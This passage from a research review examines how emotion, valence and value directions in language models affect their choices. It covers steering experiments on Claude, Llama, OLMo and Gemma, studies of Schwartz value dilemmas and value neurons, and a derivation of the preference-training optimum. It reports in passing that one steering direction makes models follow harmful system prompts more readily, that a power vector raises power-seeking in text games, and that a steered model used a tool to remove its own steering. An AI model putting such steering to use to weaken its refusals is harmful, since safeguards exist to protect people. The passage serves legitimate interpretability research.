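These figures may understate the effect of steering. In most Elo systems, one option's gain is another's loss. If the average over all 64 activities stayed fixed, the unsteered half must have fallen by 212 points when "blissful" raised the steered half by 212. A steered activity would then beat an unsteered one that had the same rating before steering 92% of the time with "blissful" and 3% of the time with "hostile". The paper doesn't state its Elo settings, as Hong (2026) points out in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, so any conversion from Elo points to win rates is approximate.

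Steering didn't override strong preferences on either reading of the 212-point change. Adding 212 points to the fraud option would raise the chance of the model choosing it over the tables option from 1% to about 3%, or to 11% if the tables option also lost 212 points. In Gemma, steering overrode even the preference for harmless tasks.

The push in Claude was also very large, at half the average length of the activations and at several layers. In Hong's reading of the original chart, the natural "blissful" readings for the 64 activities run only from about −0.02 to 0.04. If these are cosine similarities, as elsewhere in the paper, they are on a scale where the push is 0.5, roughly eight times the whole natural range. If the effect were proportional to strength, natural differences in "blissful" would be worth about

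(0.06 / 0.5) × 212 = 25 points

while the fraud and the most trusted activity are 1,882 points apart. Small pushes might have a disproportionate effect, and many emotion vectors could act together. Otherwise, the vector seems to accompany the model's preferences much more than it produces them.

It is also unclear whether the vectors change how much the model values an activity or how it interprets the activity. For example, adding the "hostile" vector at the words about formatting data might make the model treat the request as part of something malicious and turn it down for that reason.

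*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a related doubt, that the vectors may represent the situations that go with emotions. It cites Anthropic's analysis of preferred tasks in several models, published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which emotion readings correlated with arousal (the intensity of an emotion) at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the readings tracked engagement more than positive feeling. However, engagement alone can't explain the steering results, because steering toward hostility, which is also an intense emotion, made activities less attractive.

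### The same experiment in Llama

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so Hong rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, using the same number of stories and the same 64 activities:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for a positive emotion | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation for "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo change from steering with the positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
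| Elo change from steering with "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |

The correlations replicate almost exactly, but the steering results do not. Only 3 of the 35 vectors shifted the ratings in the expected direction. A loss of 4.6 points lowers the chance that an option is chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to 49.3%.

Hong suggests that positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls, and that Llama's small logit gaps compress every rating. But compression alone probably doesn't explain the difference from Claude, because Llama's range of ratings was at most about four times narrower, while its shift from the positive emotion was 46 times smaller.

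The layer steered may matter more. Hong steered Llama at layer 21 of 32, two thirds of the way through the network, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's middle layers. In Gemma, steering the words of a task worked best just over a third of the way through. By layer 21, Llama may already have passed its evaluation of each activity on to later tokens.

Other replications mostly cover how the emotion vectors relate to one another. For example, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies the method to the base model Gemma-2-27B but does not include steering. The causal result for Claude therefore still has no successful replication on the same task.

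### Two meaningless zones

When a model chooses between activities, their merits affect the choice as well as the steering. Berg and Kaiser instead used pairs of labels with no merits, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Their main model was OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and they repeated most of the work on six other models.

Berg and Kaiser derived their direction from 448 short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half describe contentment, absorption in a task, relief or serenity, such as when code compiles on the first try. The other half describe distress, frustration, weariness or dread, such as when a login page keeps reloading. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for the two halves, then removed from it the ten main directions in which activations varied across a set of neutral passages.

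In each session, the researchers ask the model twelve times, six in each zone, to write a few sentences about its present experience there. They pick one zone at random and add the valence direction at the middle layer throughout that zone's turns. The dose runs from −1 to 1, and in OLMo a full dose is 30% as long as a typical activation. After switching the steering off, they ask the model to choose which zone to continue in.

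The steered zone was assigned at random, so it is no more common in the training text than the other. Frequency therefore can't explain a consistent lean towards whichever zone received the positive direction, though it could still explain part of what a model prefers among real activities or colours.

OLMo did lean that way. In one session with a full negative dose, it described Zone N1 as a place of flickering lights and oppressive silence, and Zone W6 as a lively city full of music, and it chose W6. Anyone who read that transcript would probably make the same choice, so a hidden signal isn't needed to explain the result in this version of the experiment.

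### Separating the words from the KV cache

Steering leaves traces in both the text of a session and the KV cache. A steered model writes gloomier or happier passages, and the cache stores the keys and "value" vectors computed during steering, which the model uses again when it chooses.

Berg and Kaiser separate the two by measuring the choice twice on the same transcript. The first measurement uses the original cache. For the second, they run the finished transcript through the network again with no steering, which gives a fresh cache behind identical words. The margin is the log probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name, and the two effects are:

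text channel = margin with the fresh cache

hidden-state channel = margin with the original cache − margin with the fresh cache

If the margin were 2.0 with the original cache and 1.2 with the fresh one, the words would account for 1.2 and the hidden states for the other 0.8. Over 300 sessions with OLMo, both contributions rose with the dose.

Even without steering, a model can process the same words in different emotional states. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two prompts about a ten-year marriage, one saying things had been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". Both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In Claude's late layers, the "happy" reading during that sentence was higher after the good news. Berg and Kaiser create a difference of this kind artificially and test whether a choice depends on it.

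### Keeping the text fixed

The effect of the hidden-state channel might still depend on the words, because the model wrote them under steering. For example, a cache produced under gloomy steering could affect the choice only because it matches the gloomy text.

Berg and Kaiser therefore used a second design, in which OLMo writes all twelve passages without steering. They then process the finished transcript once for each dose, adding the direction only at the turns about one zone. The text is then the same at every dose, and steering is again off when the model chooses.

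In one printed example, OLMo had described Zone W6 as a cosy room with a fireplace and Zone H0 as a sterile laboratory. The margin in favour of W6 was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with a full positive dose on the turns about W6. If we count only these two answers, the probability of choosing W6 rises from 86% to 97%. OLMo chose W6 in both cases. The researchers subtract the unsteered margin in every session because it reflects the descriptions, here the cosy one of W6, and not the steering.

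Over 160 sessions, the margin rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as in the first design. Across all seven models, the estimates from the two designs differed detectably in only three, by 11% to 16%. Evidently, the words and the cache don't have to agree for the dose to raise the margin.

Steering shifted the model's later choice even when the steered turns contained no descriptions. In these turns, the researchers told the model only that it was now in a certain zone and left the reply empty.

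Berg and Kaiser could also detect the effect in OLMo, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B at one thirty-second of full strength, applied in all six turns. For OLMo, that is less than 1% of the typical length of an activation, so it is much less likely to force the network into an unnatural state than the push in the Claude experiment.

The stored effect takes different forms in different models. Berg and Kaiser built mixed caches, with keys from the steered run and "value" vectors from the unsteered run, or the reverse. In Llama, the keys accounted for most of the effect, so steering mainly changes how much attention the stored tokens receive. In Qwen3-14B, the "value" vectors accounted for most of it, so steering mainly changes what the attention heads copy from those tokens. Both contributed in OLMo.

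### Is it valence that moves the choice?

For comparison, Berg and Kaiser steered with 24 random directions of the same length. In OLMo, the random directions' effects centred near zero and were much smaller than the valence direction's. If the valence direction were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 25 only 4% of the time.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, because they don't correspond to any concept in the network. The researchers therefore used the same general method to build three more directions: indoors against outdoors, large against small, and fast against slow. They first checked that each direction worked. For instance, when they asked OLMo about the scale of its surroundings, adding the "large" direction raised the margin for "large" over "small" by 4.09. In the five models with a clear valence effect, all three directions moved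 the choice of zone less than valence did. Some of them lowered the steered zone's margin whether the researchers added or subtracted them, as though any steering made the model less likely to choose that zone. Valence had the clearest effect that changed sign with the dose.

Berg and Kaiser also tested for salience, the hardest objection to the task experiment in Gemma. They kept everything else the same but asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If positive steering just made a zone stand out, or if the direction merely meant "yes", the model should name that zone more often in answer to both questions. Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one, and in OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B it was considerably larger than before.

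Steering might also have damaged the models' memory of a zone, so the researchers asked them to repeat the first passage about it word for word. Accuracy hardly changed with the steering dose in five of the seven models.

The direction may partly represent success and failure, because many of the pleasant passages describe things going well and many of the unpleasant ones describe things going wrong. Jiang and colleagues found a direction for expected success that had no such effect on which listed option a model picked. This is evidence against success being the whole explanation, though they used a different model and task.

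Steering along the direction also affected OLMo's tool use. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo by default and gave it a tool that cleared the steering, without telling it what the steering did. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns under a full negative dose, 7% under random directions and 4% to 5% under positive doses. OLMo could see the steered text in these conversations, so this result doesn't show whether it responded to that text or to the steering itself.

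### Another person's visit

In all these sessions, the prompt describes the model itself as being in the zone. The cache might therefore hold something like a record of how the model's own visit went, or it might hold a property of the zone. To compare these possibilities, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visits the zones. They steered only the passages about her visits and then asked the model for its own choice.

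Steering Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering the model's own visits. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio ranged from 0.64 to 1.22 with other wordings of the question, but steering the model's own visits did not have a consistently larger effect in any model.

When the model and Maya both made visits in one conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on hers. The researchers also asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone and so had no basis for a preference. Steering changed the model's predictions about Sam at least as much as its own choice.

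The network therefore seems to attach value mainly to the option. It stores something closer to "Zone K7 is good" than to "I enjoyed Zone K7", and uses this whoever is choosing. An explanation of value bias needs a signal of this kind, because a model isn't choosing for itself when it says how many hours a person watches television.

### From base model to preference training

The developers of OLMo-2 publish the network as it stood after each stage of training, which lets researchers look for the stage where the effect appears. Berg and Kaiser took 80 transcripts that the finished model had written under steering and ran them through four versions:

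| Version | Stage just completed | Effect of words and of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Base | text prediction | both small |
| SFT | imitation of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) | both larger than in the base model |
| DPO | preference training on pairs of answers | both much larger, near their final size |
| Instruct | rewards for answers that a program can check | hidden-state effect slightly smaller than after DPO |

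The valence direction itself hardly changed. The directions built separately in the base model and the model after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.995, and using each version's own direction made no real difference to the results. Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO connects an existing representation of valence to choice.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar division, in which the emotion vectors come from pretraining and later training changes how strongly they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training increased the activation of the "broody" and "gloomy" vectors and decreased that of "enthusiastic".

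The similarity of 0.995 does not by itself show that the valence direction is unusually stable. If later training barely altered the middle layer, almost any direction would stay the same, including the one for indoors against outdoors. Measuring the same similarity for the three concept directions would show whether valence is more stable than they are.

The growth during DPO may also reflect a general change in how the model answers questions. The base model hardly responded even to the visible words, perhaps because it was poor at answering this kind of question, but that can't fully explain the growth, since the effect remained fairly small after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Preference training might also make a model's choices more decisive, much as instruction tuning concentrated Gemma's random numbers on 17. Every margin would then grow, along with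 the model's response to any influence. Running the concept directions through all four versions would also help test this. If their effects grew by the same factor, DPO would have sharpened the model's choices without tying them to valence in particular.

### Why Gemma-3-27B is an exception

Berg and Kaiser found no robust hidden-state effect in two of their seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. But when they combined the questions about continuing and avoiding into one measure, the valence direction had a larger effect than all 24 random directions in every model, including these two. In Qwen3-32B, this result came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma the effect shrank again at the largest doses.

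Steering of any kind seems to disrupt Gemma. It tended to choose the steered zone less often whatever the direction, it responded strongly to random directions, and it recalled the passages less well as steering got stronger. Steering either way along the indoors-outdoors direction made Gemma less likely to answer "indoor". Llama had a similar problem with one direction but still showed a clear effect of valence, so such problems alone can't explain Gemma's result.

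Yet Gemma-3-27B is the model whose choices Gilg and colleagues controlled almost completely, with a direction learned from its choices of tasks. They steered only the words of the two tasks, and the model chose at later tokens, so their effect also had to travel through stored states behind unchanged text. Gemma can evidently carry a hidden preference from one place to another. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

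| | Gilg and colleagues | Berg and Kaiser |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | the model's choices of tasks | passages about feelings |
| Layer (of 62) | 23 | 31 |
| Largest push, relative to typical activations | 6% | 15% |
| Where they added it | the words of both tasks, with opposite signs | earlier turns about one zone |
| Options | real tasks | meaningless labels |

The source of the direction is the most obvious explanation. Perhaps Gemma represents how pleasant a passage is separately from how much it favours an option, and only the second affects its choices.

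But a direction built from emotions can change what Gemma does. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, averages vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud" and adds the result at layer 40 of the same model. Gemma then agreed more often with users' false or doubtful claims, which it did about 17% of the time without steering. This doesn't show that such a direction can affect a later choice. The post measures agreement rather than choices between options, and the steering acts on the reply itself, so nothing has to carry over from an earlier turn.

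There is better evidence that the layer matters. In the task experiment, steering lost much of its effect after layer 26, and Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31. In the earlier report by Gilg's team, even a direction learned from Gemma's own choices had only a weak effect at layer 31, so the failure of a valence direction there is only weak evidence about valence.

Llama 3.1 8B also allows a rough comparison. Hong's emotion vectors had almost no effect on its choices at layer 21 of 32, while Berg and Kaiser's valence direction had a clear effect at layer 16. Both studies derived their directions from short texts about feelings and steered the model strongly. But the tasks differ, and it may be easier to influence a choice between meaningless zones than one between helping someone and defrauding them.

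The strength of the steering probably contributed as well. Gilg and colleagues stopped at 6% because Gemma's answers became less coherent beyond that. When they steered every token at layer 25, a strength of 10% made 97% of its answers incoherent. Berg and Kaiser's full dose for Gemma was 15%. They screened for incoherent text, but accepted a dose if three quarters of the turns weren't too short or repetitive. Steering this strong might well make Gemma choose the steered zone less often whatever the direction represented, which would also explain its response to random directions.

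The layer and the strength of the push therefore look like better explanations than the source of the direction, but nobody has varied them one at a time. A direct test would run both directions in Gemma at layers 23 and 31, with pushes of 6% or less, on both the tasks and the zones. If the valence direction controlled choices at layer 23, the source of the direction would matter little. If it failed there while the direction learned from choices worked on the zones as well as the tasks, Gemma would have a preference signal separate from its representation of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

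## Human values such as security and benevolence

The options in the last few experiments differed in how good or bad they were, but many real choices involve a trade-off between two good things. A government that could prevent attacks by monitoring everyone's messages has to weigh safety against privacy, and a model that advises it has to favour one of them.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten broad human values, which he found across many cultures. He arranged them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Security, conformity and tradition lie opposite self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself) lie opposite power and achievement.

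### Ten models in 36 dilemmas

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used this circle to write dilemmas for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They formed 12 pairs of opposed values and wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one scenario, a country plans a dam that would secure its dominance over the region, which serves power, but devastate ecosystems downstream, which goes against universalism. GPT-4o turned the scenarios into 1,440 questions, then rated from 1 to 6 how far each model's answer served a given value. Its ratings agreed with those of three students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

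The study deals only with written answers, not with sampling or network internals. For two of the models, it gives the full ranking when the prompt takes no side:

| Value | Rank in GPT-5.2 | Rank in Qwen3-Max | Values it competed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 3 | self-direction, stimulation |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 | power, achievement |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | power, achievement |
| Self-direction | 4 | 4 | security, conformity, tradition |
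| Conformity | 5 | 7 | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| Tradition | 6 | 6 | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| Achievement | 7 | 8 | universalism, benevolence |
| Stimulation | 8 | 5 | security, conformity, tradition |
| Power | 9 | 10 | universalism, benevolence |
| Hedonism | 10 | 9 | conformity, tradition |

The last column shows a weakness of the ranking. GPT-5.2 never had to choose between security and universalism, its top two values, because they aren't opposites on the circle. The ranking therefore compares scores measured against different alternatives. The scenarios also attach consequences to the values, so a model could reject the dam because of the damage downstream without favoring universalism over power in general.

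The top of the ranking fits other results. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that most of 44 models put benevolence, security and self-direction first. But models may not have a single consistent ranking. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) compared values in pairs and found cycles in nearly all its models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any when the largest models chose between concrete outcomes. *The Staircase of Ethics* also suggests that models favour universalism and benevolence because such altruistic values are so common in training data, in which case the preference would partly reflect frequency rather than a judgement of worth.

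### How much the wording matters

The ranking depends on how the models are asked. Zhang and colleagues also gave them Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and what matters to them, with no conflict to resolve. All ten models ranked benevolence and tradition higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, while nine ranked conformity lower and eight ranked universalism lower.

Next, the researchers asked the models to argue for one side as a stakeholder, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model argued for it, lower when no side was assigned, and lowest when the model argued against it. On average, scores were 2.46 points higher when models argued for a value than when they argued against it. This mostly shows that models argue for the side they are told to take.

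An explicit instruction had an even stronger effect. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were instructed to treat one value as their supreme principle, that value ranked first every time, even when it was hedonism or power. Two of these 20 tests were uninformative because the value already ranked first without the instruction.

Some preferences were harder to shift. When Zhang and colleagues invited criticism of each value, all ten models' answers about self-direction and universalism were still neutral or favourable on average. When they invited praise, the answers about power and conformity were still slightly negative. A prompt that demanded an immediate, binding choice made all ten models favour security more and hedonism less. But the prompt also warned that delay would cause systemic failure, and a mention of danger might favour security even without time pressure.

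*RobotValues* tests models as planners for household robots, asking them to choose between two actions that serve different values. Telling the models which value to prioritize steered their choices there too, but sometimes failed to override their default preference. An instruction that fully controls what a model argues may therefore not fully control its actions.

### Value vectors from ordinary chats

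A model can favour security because of its training or because the prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether training and prompting work through the same parts of the network. They examined the networks mostly while the models wrote answers or rated statements. They worked mainly with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the main tests on four other models.

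They took 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer them twice. One set of answers had no system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. For the other set, the system prompt stated a value, for example by telling the model that it values stimulation. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value and layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over every token of an answer and computed

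value vector = average over answers that express the value − average over answers that don't

The learned vector, which the paper calls "intrinsic", comes from the answers given without a system prompt, and the prompted vector comes from the answers given with one. Neither is related to the "value" vectors inside attention heads.

The learned vector may represent more than a value. Within each set, the answers that express achievement respond to different questions from the answers that don't. For example, advice on getting a promotion expresses achievement, while advice on not tying self-worth to productivity doesn't. If more of the questions in the first group are about careers, the vector will partly represent careers. The words it makes more likely include "project", "business" and "strategic", which is consistent with this.

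### Separating the shared part

For the same value, the learned and prompted vectors point in partly the same direction. To test what each can do without the other, Han and colleagues subtract the overlap:

learned part alone = learned − (learned · prompted / prompted · prompted) × prompted

The dots stand for dot products, which measure how much two vectors point the same way. Swapping the two vectors gives the prompted part alone.

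For other analyses, the researchers use a shared axis and a perpendicular axis for the contrast between the vectors. If the two vectors have equal length, the shared axis runs halfway between them. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, each extends 0.89 along the shared axis, and they extend 0.45 in opposite directions along the contrast axis.

Han and colleagues then steered by adding each vector at every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, they nearly always used layers 12 to 15 of 28, and in Llama layers 11 to 14 of 32. The table shows how much steering Qwen2.5-7B raised the score for the target value, averaged over ten values and five languages, although the vectors came from English text:

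| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Learned part alone | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted part alone | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, removing the overlap reduces the learned vector's effect by about three quarters and the prompted vector's by only about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds something of its own. In free-form answers, however, both vectors lose about half their effect. The questionnaire format may explain why the results differ. A questionnaire score rises whenever the model agrees more readily with statements about the value, so a direction that makes the model more agreeable would raise the score for any value.

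The questionnaire scores would probably also be lower on a new test, because the researchers picked the layers that worked best on that questionnaire. They multiplied each vector by 4, so it moved the activations four times as far as the natural gap between answers that express a value and answers that don't. They chose this strength because it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than five points, which limits the damage but doesn't keep the network in its normal range.

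In the four additional models, the learned vector also raised questionnaire scores by 0.66 to 1.12 points, and the prompted vector raised them by 0.87 to 1.81 points.

Plotted in two dimensions, the ten shared axes form groups that roughly match Schwartz's circle, with universalism near benevolence. The contrast axes show no such pattern. An accidental overlap would not explain this structure, which suggests that the shared part represents what the values mean. It doesn't show that the network favours any of them, because a network could represent power and achievement as related without favouring either.

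### Value neurons

Each neuron in an MLP adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Han and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that push the stream towards a value. They kept the 15% whose vectors had the largest component in the plane spanned by the learned and prompted vectors. They classed a neuron as shared, learned-only or prompted-only if its component in that plane lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding axis.

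Shared neurons outnumbered both prompted-only and learned-only neurons at every threshold the researchers tried. If the neurons pointed in random directions, the three groups would be about equal in size, so the larger shared group supports a common mechanism. Multiplying the activity of shared neurons by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for prompted-only neurons and 0.39 for learned-only ones. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, amplifying any of the groups raised scores in English but lowered them in the other four languages.

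An automated method that describes what activates a neuron found a recognisable connection with values for only 5% to 9% of these "value neurons". Some shared neurons for security respond to institutional risk and safety, but one of Llama's shared neurons for achievement responds to Scorpion, a character in the *Mortal Kombat* video games. The selection depends on what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not on what activates it, so it can include neurons that have little to do with values.

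### What a prompt adds

Subtracting the learned vector for a value from the prompted one should show what the system prompt contributes. These differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 across the ten values, whereas they would point in unrelated directions if each prompt only strengthened the value it names. Han and colleagues think their common direction represents compliance with instructions in general.

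Tests unrelated to values support these findings. Steering along this direction made a model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly helped with strict formatting requirements that the model couldn't meet without steering. It also made models more willing to follow system prompts that encourage harmful answers.

The two vectors also promote different words. In the final layer, the prompted vector for achievement mostly promotes words like "success" and "goals", while the learned one promotes a wider range of words. Prompts that described behaviour without naming the value narrowed the vocabulary nearly as much as prompts that named it, so the narrowing isn't just the model repeating the value's name.

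### Stated and learned ideals in sampling

GPT-4's samples shifted towards an ideal both when the prompt supplied grades and when the ideal could come only from the model. Han and colleagues' results make it plausible that both shifts use some of the same machinery. If so, the glubbing experiment is a fair model of how GPT-4 answers a question about television without grades.

The prompt-specific part instead supports a sceptical reading of the glubbing experiment, in which the model was following a hint. A general compliance signal could produce this behaviour, and a question without grades would not trigger it in the same way. The two cases are only loosely similar, though, because a list of grades is information about a hobby, while a system prompt about stimulation is an instruction about what to value.

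Researchers could test this by subtracting the compliance direction while a model gives samples. If cooperation drives the glubbing shift, that shift should shrink and the television shift should remain. If both persist, researchers could take a direction from the graded lists and apply it to the bare questions, to see whether the samples move towards the model's own ideals.

### Expressing a value and choosing by it

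A model can express a value in text without choosing an option because of it. An answer about door locks may express concern for security only because the user asked about locks. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by the values they expressed, so the resulting vectors could control how the model writes without affecting how it compares options. In Han and colleagues' own dilemmas, another run of GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer expressed the target value more, so this test also measured expression rather than choice.

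Evidence is mixed on whether the values a model expresses predict its behaviour. A post on the Alignment Forum, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, ranked values by how strongly models expressed them in answers to chat questions. The rankings only sometimes predicted what the models did in a separate test. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were worse at acting as a person who holds a given value than at selecting the action that best reflects it, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

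Han and colleagues' best evidence about choices comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model picks its next action. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering with the benevolence vector reduced both. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects, so the vectors do influence the model's actions. But they could do this by making the model play a ruthless or kind character, without changing which action it treats as better.

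*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) first tests whether a model agrees with a statement of a value, then has it choose between two actions, one of which fits the value. In this design, steering only at the words of one action, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks, could help to show whether a security vector makes that action more attractive or only makes the model talk more about safety.

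## Explanations from training text and preference training

Some evidence points to pretraining as the origin of value bias, and some points to preference training. Llama 3 70B already leaned towards ideals as a base model, while in OLMo-2 valence gained most of its influence on choices during DPO. Sivaprasad and colleagues list the source of the ideals as an open question and say they have separated the possibilities "only coarsely so far".

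The main candidates predict different things about a model's samples. They disagree most about skewed quantities with high ideals, such as books read in a year:

| Cause | Base model | Spread of samples | Shift for books read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mixes reports with advice | already leans towards the ideal | wider than the real spread | towards the ideal |
| Preference training rewards good options | little or no lean | about the same | towards the ideal |
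| Preference training rewards typical answers | little or no lean | narrower | away from the ideal |

### Reports and advice in the same text

Web text contains reports of how much television people watch and advice about how much they should watch. A question with "average" in it resembles the reports, and one with "ideal" resembles the advice. A question with neither word could match either, so a model that continues text as people would might sometimes answer with a typical amount and sometimes with a recommended one.

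Suppose three quarters of the relevant passages are reports, with a mean of 3 hours and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest are advice, with a mean of 1 hour and a standard deviation of 0.5. The samples then average

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 hours

The normalised alpha is 0.25, which is the share of advice in the mixture. The mixture's standard deviation is 1.25, larger than that of the reports alone. The network could produce this result just by having learned both kinds of passage, advice and reports, without weighing how good each option is.

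Training text could also misrepresent how common things are. Positivity bias, the tendency to use pleasant words more than unpleasant ones, could make good options look more common than they are. Reporting bias, the tendency to write about the notable and leave out the ordinary, could do the same for good or bad options, since a marathon and a ten-hour television binge are both more notable than a normal evening. But value bias is a gap between the model's samples and its estimate of the average, and learning distorted frequencies should distort both. These biases could explain the gap only if the model based its averages on published statistics and its samples on anecdotes.

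Sivaprasad and colleagues saw something like positivity bias when they gave a model descriptions with both good and bad points and asked it to summarise each in one adjective. The model consistently picked favourable adjectives. They call this observation anecdotal, and they used only categories with positive associations. Preference training could also produce this pattern, because raters may like kind summaries.

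Researchers could test this directly by taking a model with published training data, sorting the passages about each quantity into reports and advice, and checking whether the share of advice predicts the normalised alpha.

### Copying what people choose

Training text also describes people's choices, and a model might adopt those choices as its own. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with prompts in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They invented two currencies of equal worth, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. They swapped the names in half the sessions.

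The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a safe option that paid 10, 8 or 5 of one currency. Both models took the safe option more often when it came in the currency people liked. This preference weakened as the safe amount fell, most clearly at 5, half of what the lottery paid.

In a second study, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice isn't evidence that they like Tenits more, since anyone would take the larger amount of two equal currencies. The models still favoured Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models infer preferences from behaviour that doesn't reveal any. However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", so guessing that people like Tenits more isn't unreasonable.

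They also gave the models abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, the habit of weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models' loss aversion followed the estimate in the abstract they were given, even though the literature treats loss aversion as a bias. This may simply be because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided.

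These results concern listed choices and outputs, and they support only part of the training-text explanation. Descriptions of what people do can evidently change what a model chooses. But the models copied the described behaviour whether or not it was sensible, which is closer to a descriptive component than a prescriptive one. A few sentences in a tuned model's prompt may also affect its choices quite differently from billions of sentences in pretraining.

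### The optimum of preference training

Preference training makes a more exact prediction. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to score answers as raters would, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. For one prompt, let p(y) be the original probability of answer y, q(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

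average of r(y) − β × average of log(q(y) / p(y))

with both averages taken over answers drawn from q. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and β sets how much that movement costs.

To find the best q, let Z be the sum of p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z makes these products add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, which I will write as t(y) in the next line. The objective then becomes

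β × log Z − β × average of log(q(y) / t(y))

Only the second term depends on q. The average in it is the divergence between q and t, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The optimum is therefore

q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation of repetitive answers on this formula.

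Mathematicians call the operation an exponential tilt. Here it is applied to three possible answers about television:

| Hours | Original probability | Reward / β | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 46% |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 37% |
| 4 | 30% | −0.5 | 17% |

The mean falls from 3 hours to 2.7. The tilt adds reward/β to each option's logit, so the logit for 2 hours rises by 1 relative to the logit for 4 hours.

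A tilt can arise without preference training. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, use the same formula, with β absorbed into the reward, to get better answers from a finished model by scoring its outputs. So finding that a tilt describes a model's samples well doesn't identify the training stage responsible.

Their treatment of unfinished answers also bears on where to look in the network. The answer "2.5" takes several tokens, and the model must choose the "2" before generating the rest. The correct score for a partial answer is the logarithm of the average of e^(reward) over the ways the original model might finish it. To follow the tilt exactly, the network would therefore need to estimate at the first digit how good the finished number will be.

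### A bell curve and a straight-line reward

Suppose the original probabilities follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the reward rises by *k* for each extra hour. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of

−(x − m)² / (2s²) + kx/β

Completing the square turns this into

−(x − m − ks²/β)² / (2s²) + a constant

This is another bell curve with the same width, and its mean has moved by

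shift = k × variance / β

The variance matters because a wide distribution gives distant options enough probability for the reward to affect them. If two quantities have the same reward slope but one has twice the standard deviation, the wider one should shift four times as much. If the shift instead comes from a mixture of reports and advice, it should depend on the distance between the average and the ideal. Comparing many everyday quantities could distinguish the two explanations.

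In the glubbing experiment, the standard deviation was 15, so the variance was 225. GPT-4's shifts of −8.5 and +1.7 hours then give

k/β when low is good = −8.5 / 225 = −0.038

k/β when high is good = 1.7 / 225 = 0.008

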